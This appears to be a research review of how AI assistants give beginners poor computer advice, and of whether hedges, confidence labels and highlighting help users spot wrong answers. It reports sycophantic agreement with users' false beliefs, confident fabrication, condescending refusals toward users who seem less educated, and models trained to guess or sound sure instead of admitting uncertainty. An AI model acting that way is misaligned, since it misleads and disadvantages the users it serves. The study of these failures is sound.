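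After discovering that assistants make things up, 49% of respondents said their trust had stayed the same, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Several relied on gut feeling and checked only answers that seemed odd. That would probably catch advice to turn off a screen lock, but not a false answer that matches what the user already believes.

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six general-knowledge questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They were free to use the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Many still accepted wrong answers, so the lack of internet access in the Canadian experiment probably doesn't fully explain why people there followed bad advice.

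Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing opinion of chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked everything, including correct answers, because they assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others never felt the need to check. Neither habit helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. People who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. This is only a correlation, and two assistants can make the same mistake, so it is weak support for using one to check another.

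Experienced users also find checking difficult. Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* used an AI interviewer to question 129 people who had signed up for the company's courses, most of whom used AI every day. Of these, 51% described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test or another person. The most common reason participants gave for finding checking hard was that they didn't know enough about the subject. The researchers had expected it to be lack of time. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's gardening advice.

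Eighteen of the interviewees gave a substantial account of a mistake they had missed, and half of them said it had changed how they worked. Some now had Claude quote its source before making a recommendation, or approved each step of a long task separately. They could learn from these mistakes because they eventually found out about them. Someone whose router has had an open port for a year may not know about it, and so may not have learned to distrust the advice that led to it.

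## Do beginners' own words lead the assistant to worse answers?

A beginner's message can lead to a worse answer in two ways. It may contain a mistaken belief that the assistant accepts and builds on. Its wording may also suggest that the writer has little education or limited English, and the assistant may answer such people differently. There is good recent evidence that assistants accept mistaken beliefs, but much less about how today's assistants treat people who seem less educated.

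### A virus from the neighbour's Wi-Fi

Suppose someone asks, "Which app will clean the virus my neighbour's Wi-Fi gave me?" The user is asking only for the name of an app, but assumes that the device has a virus, that the virus came over the Wi-Fi, and that an app will remove it.

An assistant that accepts all three beliefs might reply as follows (both replies here are invented):

> Sorry to hear that! Install a well-known antivirus app, run a full scan and delete whatever it finds. Stay off your neighbour's Wi-Fi from now on.

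A reply that corrects them might be:

> You probably didn't get a virus from using your neighbour's Wi-Fi. What did you see that made you think you have one? If it was a warning in your web browser, it's safest to close the page without calling the number or installing anything it offers.

"Unlikely" is the right word in the correction. "Impossible" would be too strong, because an attacker on the same network can sometimes break into a device that lacks security updates.

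The first reply suggests a scan with a reputable app, which rarely does harm, but the assistant never finds out what the user saw. If it was a fake warning on a web page, the scan will probably find nothing, and the user may conclude that the app has dealt with the virus. They will then avoid the neighbour's Wi-Fi, which was probably harmless, and may believe the next fake warning.

### How often do assistants accept a false belief?

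Assistants are better at rejecting a false claim when the user asks directly whether it is true than when the question assumes it. For *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) collected false claims from real chatbot conversations and social media, then tested 15 models on questions that assumed the claims were true. One question was how far people should live from 5G towers to avoid radiation, which assumes that the towers emit harmful radiation. OpenAI's o1 did best but reinforced the false claim in 25.8% of its answers, compared with 37.3% for GPT-4 and 57% for Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama was right 81.8% of the time on multiple-choice questions about whether such claims were true, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of its failures.

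Those models are now old, but the result affects how to read other tests. In the 2023 test of ChatGPT and Bard, the researchers asked directly about each false belief. Both chatbots would probably have done worse on questions like the one about the neighbour's Wi-Fi.

Newer models still fail to challenge many false beliefs. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions at five levels of strength, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim. They tested reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. These models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 26% and GPT-5 Mini at about 32%. They failed more often when the user stated the belief more strongly,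 and at the strongest level they failed on 37% to 70%.

Beginners seldom demand an article with citations, so the figures for the strongest level probably overstate their risk. The question about the neighbour's Wi-Fi is closer to the middle of the scale, where the user is confident but not insistent. Reasoning made the models somewhat more accurate overall, but they also gave fewer neutral answers, so when they were wrong they were more likely to take a definite side.

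Fewer tests cover false beliefs about technology. One is BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsensical questions, 40 of them about software, according to the project's own description, *bullshit benchmark*. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time until the second half of 2025. Anthropic's Claude models then objected to more than 70% of them, and later to more than 90%, while GPT and Gemini models improved less.

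This shows that models can learn to object, but not how well they handle beginners. The questions contain made-up frameworks and misused technical terms, whereas a beginner's mistake is often a reasonable but wrong guess. The scoring also favours bluntness, so a gentle correction that helped a beginner could score lower than a flat rejection. According to Arena, three AI models grade each answer as a clear objection, a partial one or an acceptance of the nonsense. A methodology critique, *BullshitBench v2*, argues that this mixes up the ability to detect nonsense with the style of the reply.

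Small models can do much worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) put 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist, to a model that runs on the user's own device. The model confidently made up an answer to 69.1% of them, at least 42 percentage points more than comparable small models. It was rarely too cautious, declining to answer only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions. Someone who asks such a model where to find a setting that doesn't exist may well get made-up directions.

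An assistant can also challenge users too much. GPT-5 Mini did not agree with about 26% of the true claims in Sathyanathan and colleagues' test. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that adding an unreliable check for false assumptions makes a model's answers worse overall. A beginner who correctly reports that their account has been hacked needs help at once, and debating whether it happened would delay that help.

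### Corrections that people miss

Even when an assistant corrects a false belief, the user may not notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements taken from academic tests in five languages. Some messages came from a supposed student who wanted search terms for an exam topic, and others from a supposed professor looking for papers.

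The models objected to the false statement in 65.3% of their answers, but usually without stating plainly that it was false. They used phrases such as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification", and in 29.4% of all answers they mixed objections with praise or agreement. The answers averaged about 47 lines, and any objection took up only two or three of them.

The researchers then showed some of these answers to 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese, who rated the accuracy of each statement before and after reading the answer. English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate 28.7% of the time after an indirect correction and 46.7% of the time after an explicit one. German speakers gave similar ratings. Chinese speakers' beliefs clearly changed only after answers that mixed agreement with an indirect correction. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about 25 people,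 so this difference between languages could be due to chance.

The statements were about difficult academic subjects. A correction about Wi-Fi may be easier to follow, but the same thing could happen. An assistant might write, "It's great that you're acting quickly! While infections over Wi-Fi are relatively uncommon, here are five apps that can help." A researcher could count that as a correction, but a worried user would probably go straight to the list of apps.

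### Students with an agreeable chatbot

In a longer conversation, an assistant can agree with one mistake after another. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects people who are new to a subject. Their 24 participants were novices in machine learning but not beginners with computers. They were undergraduates who knew some programming, and 21 had taken or were taking an introductory machine learning course.

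Each student tried to fix two programs that learn from data, one to predict people's incomes and the other to predict the quality of wine. The researchers had planted four errors in each. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program, and used a more sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other. The researchers told only the more sycophantic one to agree with the student. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, and both received a list of the student's likely misconceptions, written by another model that could see the solutions.

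| Result | Less sycophantic chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement in the program's predictions (100% = all planted errors fixed) | 49.3% | 4.8% |
| Share of the work that was overreliance | 3% | 47.4% |
| Beliefs that were wrong at the start | Moved towards the truth | No clear change |
| Beliefs that were right at the start | No clear change | No clear change |

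The improvement of 4.8% was too small to distinguish from zero. Students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and were about equally willing to act on either one's advice. They did worse with the more sycophantic chatbot because it gave them worse advice when they were mistaken.

Bo and colleagues asked students, before and after each task, how sure they were that 12 statements were true or false. The less sycophantic chatbot made students' confidence match the facts better, but it didn't significantly change how many statements they got right. It seems to have affected how sure students were more than whether they judged a statement true or false.

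One student spent several rounds trying to get irrelevant code from the more sycophantic chatbot to work, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Another rejected a correct warning from the less sycophantic chatbot and then rated the chatbot unreliable because of the warning.

Most students (71%) didn't notice the sycophancy. Twelve saw no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed only things like formatting or tone. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but thought the less sycophantic one offered more alternative ideas. Some blamed their own questions for the poor advice, much as the students who used Copilot blamed their prompts.

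The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary sycophancy. The researchers encouraged students to start with their own theories, which gave the chatbot something to agree with. The less sycophantic chatbot also had help from a model with access to the solutions, which an ordinary assistant wouldn't have.

Beginners with a computer problem could be better off than these students, because they may ask vaguer questions, such as "What's wrong with my laptop?", that contain no mistaken theory. But they could also be worse off, because someone who thinks they have a virus has no score to check, while the students could see how well their program was working after every change. Even with that information, many of the students followed bad advice.

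### Do people who seem less educated get worse answers?

An assistant may also respond to what it infers about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* by putting short biographies of users before multiple-choice questions. The biographies varied the user's education, level of English and country of origin. They gave 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 about science to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, and compared the answers with those the models gave without a biography.

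On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with less education and for non-native English speakers. On the science questions, only Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users in general. Overall, accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Claude also refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not refuse more often. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users. Claude declined one question because it seemed to be outside the "life experiences in your small village", though it answered the same question correctly for other users.

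These models are more than two years old, and the biographies are an imperfect stand-in for real people, who rarely describe their education before asking a question. Language models wrote many of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that they may be caricatures. But assistants can form an impression of a user without a biography. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, cite research showing that assistants infer a great deal about a user from a single conversation, and that these guesses affect how sycophantic their replies are. An assistant that remembers past conversations has even more information to draw on.

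Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested the effect of wording in requests that included no biography of the user. They took real requests in Chinese for help with writing and had a model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 models whose weights anyone can download. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but requests that were poorly organised or had a limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses.

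Less fluent requests also got worse answers overall. Zhou and colleagues rated several aspects of fluency from 1 to 4. Each extra point on one aspect went with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher out of 5, so the difference between the lowest and highest ratings would be about 0.1 to 0.4 points. By comparison, answers from a model ten times as large scored about 0.2 points higher.

That difference is real but modest, and it may not be due to prejudice against the writer. Fluency included how well the request developed its ideas, and any reader would struggle with a vague request. The test also measured the general quality of writing help, not whether technical advice was true.

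In *Pushback in a Haystack*, by contrast, students seemed to get explicit corrections more often than professors did, perhaps because the models deferred to the professors. Neither study repeats the 2024 experiment with a current model, so it is unclear whether today's assistants give less educated people less accurate computer advice.

### When adapting to a beginner helps

Beginners often need a different answer from experts, and an assistant that ignored this would serve them badly. Simpler language is the obvious example. For *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), researchers set out to test whether models write more complex text for users they take to be experts. One of their measures was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

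0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

By this formula, "Joining a Wi-Fi network does not normally install malicious software" scores about grade 11. "Wi-Fi on its own rarely gives you a virus" means almost the same thing and scores below grade 4. The false sentence "Your neighbour's Wi-Fi gave you a virus" scores about grade 4. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so its scores don't reflect accuracy, but the first two sentences show that an assistant can simplify a correction without making it less accurate.

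A beginner may also need safer steps. An expert can use a command to copy a failing disk, but a beginner who mistypes it could overwrite their photos. The best advice for the beginner may be to stop using the laptop and take it to a repair shop. This differs from Claude's refusals in 2024 because the assistant still explains the problem and bases its caution on what could go wrong. The assistant may also mistake a beginner who copies technical terms from a forum for an expert, and give them a command they can't check.

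Users can avoid some of these problems by describing what they saw without trying to explain it. "A red warning in my browser says I have a virus. What should I do?" contains none of the three beliefs in the question about the neighbour's Wi-Fi. Asking "Can Wi-Fi give my phone a virus?" should also work better, because models handle direct questions well. But users will only think to ask it if they already have some doubt. None of these studies tested whether beginners can learn to ask questions this way.

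## Do hedges and confidence labels help people spot wrong answers?

A beginner who can't judge a technical answer could still use a sign of how likely it is to be right, such as a hedge, a label like "low confidence", or highlighting on the least certain words. Researchers have tested all three. Some made people more cautious, but there is little evidence that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. None of the experiments used questions about computer problems.

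### Two gaps between people and models

A model assigns a probability to each answer it picks, and researchers can often read that probability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the confidence of people who read the answers. In the main experiments, 301 people in the US each saw a model's answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the model's own figure. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now outdated, but the study's two measures are still useful.

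The calibration gap is the difference between how well people's confidence matches the accuracy of the answers and how well the model's own confidence does. To measure it, the researchers sorted the answers into bands by confidence and calculated an average error:

sum over all bands of (answers in the band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share of answers that are right|

The average error was much larger for people than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident.

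The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the models and people tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50% and perfect judgment 100%. The models scored 75% to 78%, while people who read the models' standard explanations scored 59% or 60%. People who thought they knew a subject well did not score measurably higher than those who didn't.

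The researchers had deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to better answers would naturally have been overconfident, but this doesn't explain why they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

In a second set of experiments, the models' answers included the words "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People adjusted their confidence to match the hedges. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at spotting errors. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the hedge and the answer. A long answer about router settings may therefore be more convincing to a beginner without being any easier to judge.

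The wording in these experiments was unrelated to the model's real confidence. To estimate what better hedges would do, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the confidence, and in those cases both gaps narrowed. This was a simulation, and no participant used an assistant whose hedges reliably matched its confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models tested, including GPT-5, hedged poorly without careful prompting or extra training.

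Even with matched wording, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could sometimes tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one, like some of the people in the Canadian laptop experiment.

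### "I'm not sure, but..."

Hedges may help people more when they can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) asked 404 experienced online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. The researchers had adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot.

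One group saw the answers without hedges. In a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A fourth group saw no AI answers.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
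| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI's answers and increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges seemed to do the same to a lesser degree, but these differences could be due to chance. People without AI answers did best and took less time, mainly because the study was designed so that the assistant was wrong half the time.

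The researchers had chosen at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. Hedges could only make people more cautious in general, which helps when half the answers are wrong but would help much less with a more accurate assistant.

A further analysis suggests how the two kinds of hedge differ. The table shows how often people ended up with the correct answer.

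| | AI answer wrong, no hedge | AI answer wrong, hedged | AI answer right, no hedge | AI answer right, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with first-person hedges | 43.6% | 52.0% | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| Group with impersonal hedges | 32.8% | 48.0% | 94.8% | 83.1% |

Impersonal hedges seem to have had at least as much effect as first-person ones on the answers they were attached to, but they also led people to reject more right answers. The advantage of first-person hedges may have come partly from the answers without them. People in the first-person group overcame the AI's unhedged wrong answers 43.6% of the time, while the group that saw no hedges overcame wrong answers 33.0% of the time. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some questions may have made people warier on the others too. This is only a possible explanation, because Kim and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and didn't test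 that comparison. People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system in future.

Participants also disagreed about why the system hedged. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 thought it couldn't answer the question properly, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was trying to seem human or avoid blame for a mistake, or that its makers had restricted medical advice. People who take a hedge for legal boilerplate have little reason to check the answer. The first-person group was more likely to attribute the hedge to the system's own limitations (20.7% against 7.4%), which may be another reason "I'm not sure" worked better than "it's not clear".

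Small changes in the wording of a hedge can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% after "I'm quite sure it's". Different people also interpret the same probability words very differently, according to research reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026).

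Participants in Kim and colleagues' study still agreed with more than 70% of the hedged answers, compared with 4% in the trivia task. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason for the higher agreement is that a full explanation with links followed each hedge. If an assistant writes "I'm not sure" above six confident paragraphs about firewall settings, readers may still believe the paragraphs.

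### What people think "confidence" means

A label such as "high confidence" or "85% confident" avoids some of these wording problems, but people still have to work out what it refers to. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied such labels through interviews, a survey and an experiment, all with people in the US who already used AI. Four of the six researchers then worked at Meta, which has its own AI assistant.

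The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot conversation about a medicine's side effects. They all wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Suppose an assistant gives someone ten steps for moving their photos to a new phone and says it is 85% confident. The interviews suggest that one person might take this to mean there is an 85% chance that the instructions are right, another that 85% of the instructions are right, and a third that 85% of them come from the cited source.

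The riskiest interpretation came from a 23-year-old who thought high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified", and that she therefore didn't need to check the answer herself. Several interviewees switched between interpretations during the interview. A company could define the term clearly, but the definition would help only users who read and remembered it.

The 1,000 adults surveyed all used AI at least monthly. Most said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident, from 79% for health advice to 59% for everyday questions. The survey didn't cover computer problems. Few people checked answers by asking a chatbot how confident it was, and many more looked online. About 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether AI answers were accurate. Steyvers and colleagues' participants did little better than guessing at a similar task, so some of that confidence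 is probably misplaced.

In the experiment, 5,151 adults each spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about snake plant care, a simple physics calculation, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw a high or low confidence indicator: a text label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence about whether sources agreed. Others saw source icons alone or no indicator.

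People rated the accuracy of the answer from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The indicator and the answer's actual correctness therefore each made a difference of only about 0.15 points. The researchers showed high and low indicators with both right and wrong answers, so the experiment tests whether people respond to such labels, not how much accurate labels would help.

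Most interviewees had preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact. But in the experiment, people trusted the chatbot least when they saw percentages and most when they saw text labels, though this difference was also small. People's stated preferences for an interface may be a poor predictor of how they will react to it.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. After that, the type of indicator no longer affected people's trust in the chatbot or their overall impression of it. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. It fell slightly further among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator.

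For beginners, a label's effect before they learn whether the advice was right matters more than its effect afterward. When bad advice fails silently, they may never learn it was wrong, so the label's small initial effect may be all the help they get.

The effects might be larger in everyday use, because each participant saw only one screenshot about somebody else's question, with no task to complete and nothing at stake. The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether a low-confidence label would stop anyone from running a command.

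### Highlighting the doubtful words

One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees suggested marking the parts of an answer that need checking. Highlighting has had mixed results in practice, although it seems more useful than a single score because only one step in a ten-step answer may be wrong.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran an experiment with 400 people to test the effect of highlighting words to which an AI model had given a low probability. Participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it good and some bad, and answered again. A quarter of them saw the advice with these words highlighted in red or pink.

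On the reasoning questions, people who saw highlighting were better at ignoring bad advice than people who saw plain advice. They also followed good advice less often, but that could be due to chance. In the jar task, they were significantly less likely to adopt a helpful estimate in full. Highlighting didn't significantly improve the balance between good and bad advice followed in either task, and it gave people a worse opinion of the advice.

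A plain reminder to verify the information did better on the reasoning questions, where people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad, but it made no such improvement on the jars. The improvement is surprising because the reminder was the same every time, so it couldn't show which advice was wrong. It may have worked by getting people to reread the question, which helps when the question contains everything needed to check the answer. A question about router settings doesn't, so the reminder might help a beginner less there.

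In a later experiment, highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people with university degrees eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw the uncertain words highlighted, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw a single score for the whole answer, and the fourth saw no sign of uncertainty.

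Highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% for right answers and from 51.7% to 57.3% for wrong ones. This may be because people took unhighlighted words as confirmed.

The drawback of the step-by-step scores was that people who saw them opened links less often and searched the web less. They opened a link on 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no scores. One of them said the tool already seemed to summarise all the key information. People who saw either step-by-step scores or a single score were also less sure of their own final answers. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the four groups.

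One problem with highlighting is that it marks words to which the model gave a low probability, and a word can have a low probability just because there are other ways to say the same thing. In instructions for changing a phone setting, a model may split the probability between "tap" and "select", which mean the same thing here, and then give a high probability to the name of a menu that no longer exists. Highlighting would mark the harmless word and leave the wrong one unmarked, and a beginner would have no way of knowing that the colour was about the choice of words.

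### When most hedged answers are right

An assistant that hedges on most of its wrong answers and few of its right ones can still seem to hedge for no reason. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant gives 100 answers and 5 are wrong. It hedges on 4 of the 5 wrong answers and 19 of the 95 right ones, so 19 of its 23 hedges are on right answers. Yet this is a fairly good assistant, because it flags 80% of its mistakes and leaves 80% of its right answers unhedged. On Steyvers and colleagues' measure of discrimination, it would score 80%, counting ties as half, slightly better than the models they tested.

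The user sees 23 hedged answers, and only 4 of them are wrong. Checking only the hedged answers still saves work, since it turns up one mistake for about every six answers checked, compared with one for every 20 if the user checks all 100. But about five out of six hedged answers are fine, and the proportion may seem even higher to the user, since some of the four mistakes could be of a kind that nobody notices. The user may well conclude that the hedges mean nothing and stop reading them.

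When people see a warning so often that they start to ignore it, researchers call this alarm fatigue. Bo and colleagues suggest that a fixed warning may work best on new users for this reason. Their experiment couldn't test the idea because each person saw only four pieces of advice. The other experiments with hedges and labels were also too short to show what happens after months of use.

The problem gets worse as assistants improve. The table shows this for an assistant that makes fewer mistakes but keeps hedging on 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones.

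| Wrong answers out of 100 | Hedged answers | Share of hedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 80% |
| 20 | 32 | 50% |
| 5 | 23 | 17% |
| 1 | about 21 | 4% |

The medical experiments correspond to the first row, where half the answers are wrong. An assistant with 5 wrong answers in 100 is closer to what people use today. If it hedged on 4 of those 5, it would have to hedge on only 4 of its 95 right answers for half of its hedged answers to be wrong.

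Whether so many hedges are worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to follow a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one. Suppose 100 people each get the 100 answers in the example and react to hedges as Kim and colleagues' participants reacted to "I'm not sure". The hedges would stop them from following about 34 wrong answers in total and make them reject about 57 right ones. People would be worse off with the hedges if both errors are equally harmful, but much better off if following a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of medical questions, so they only illustrate the trade-off, but they suggest that an assistant should save its hedges for advice that could make someone lose their files, money or account.

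### What a hedge should tell a beginner

"I'm not sure, but" tells a beginner to be careful without saying how. A more useful hedge would say which step is doubtful and how to check it. Suppose someone who is about to sell a phone asks whether they can reset it now. An assistant might reply with a general hedge (both replies are invented):

> I'm not completely sure, but your photos should be backed up, so you can go ahead and reset the phone.

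Or it might say what it doesn't know:

> Resetting the phone will erase everything on it, and I can't see whether your photos have finished uploading. First, open your photo account on a computer and look for your newest photos and some old ones. If any are missing, don't reset the phone yet.

The second reply is definite about what a reset does, because that isn't in doubt. It hedges only about the backup, which the user can check in a few minutes before doing anything irreversible. Finding some of the photos there doesn't prove that all of them are, but the check would catch a backup that had never run or had stopped months ago.

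Telling people how to check an answer is as important as telling them which part is doubtful. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, the step-by-step scores showed people where the reasoning was weak but not what to do about it, and they looked things up less often. No study here compared specific hedges like this one with general ones, so we don't know whether beginners would carry out the check.

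An assistant can also use specific hedges less often. For example, it doesn't need to warn the user that the reset option might have a different name on their phone, because they will see that for themselves.

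## Why do assistants sound surer than they are, and which changes in training help?

Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed that a model often has useful information about which of its answers are doubtful. But little of that information reaches the user, and some stages of training make the problem worse.

### Learning from confident text

Companies first train a model to predict the next word in a large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. A lot of writing about computers is confident, probably because help pages are written by people who know where the settings are, and people who don't know rarely publish anything. A model trained on this text learns the tone of instructions as well as their content, so it can write confident instructions even when it hasn't learned the correct steps.

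More accurate training text would not fully solve the problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. The proof uses the language model to test whether statements are true, by checking whether it gives them a high probability. Under certain conditions, the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the error rate of this test. The test works well for spelling, which follows patterns, but badly for birthdays, which don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

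The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

The position of a menu option on one brand of router may appear in only one manual, which makes it somewhat like a birthday. But menus follow conventions, so a model can often guess correctly, and the proof doesn't show how often computer advice will be wrong. It also doesn't make false answers inevitable, because a model can always say "I don't know".

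Pretraining alone doesn't seem to make models overconfident in their probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but matched it less well after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, so its effect depends heavily on what earns a high score.

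### Approval as a reward

Some of the scores come from people's preferences. Raters compare answers, and the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. The assistant then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. The assistant can then score higher by sounding sure than by being right. Raters who don't know the correct answer, much like beginners, have to judge mostly by how an answer sounds.

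Raters can also reward agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model so flattering and agreeable that the company began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers.

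OpenAI's standard tests had not revealed the problem, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the tests it used at the time to decide whether a model was ready for release measured sycophancy.

This case shows that users can approve of a version that is worse for them, but not how much the buttons contributed, because the update combined several changes. The same could happen with computer advice. Someone whose security camera starts working after they open a port on their router may well press thumbs-up. They would press thumbs-down only if they later discovered that the camera was exposed to the internet and went back to the conversation.

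### Tests that score "I don't know" as zero

Companies also use standard tests to help choose training methods and decide which models to release. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses AI models to grade answers to real users' questions from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some problems, such as factual errors or invented details, gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

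Suppose a 100-question test gives one point for each correct answer and deducts nothing for wrong ones. Two models each answer 70 questions correctly. For the remaining 30, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong. The second model therefore scores higher, 76 to 70. Web search improves both scores but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a wrong guess still loses no points when the search finds nothing.

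This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much of the overconfidence in today's assistants comes from tests. An experiment by Damani and colleagues, described below, gives more direct evidence that rewarding only correct answers makes a model's stated confidence less accurate.

### When is it worth answering?

A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

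If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, its average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays when this is more than 0. Multiplying by (1 − t), which is positive, gives:

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The left side simplifies to p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t.

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should respond "I don't know". On an ordinary test, the same guess would score 0.6 on average. The table shows the average score for answering at other levels of confidence.

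| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | 40% chance of being right | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary test) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
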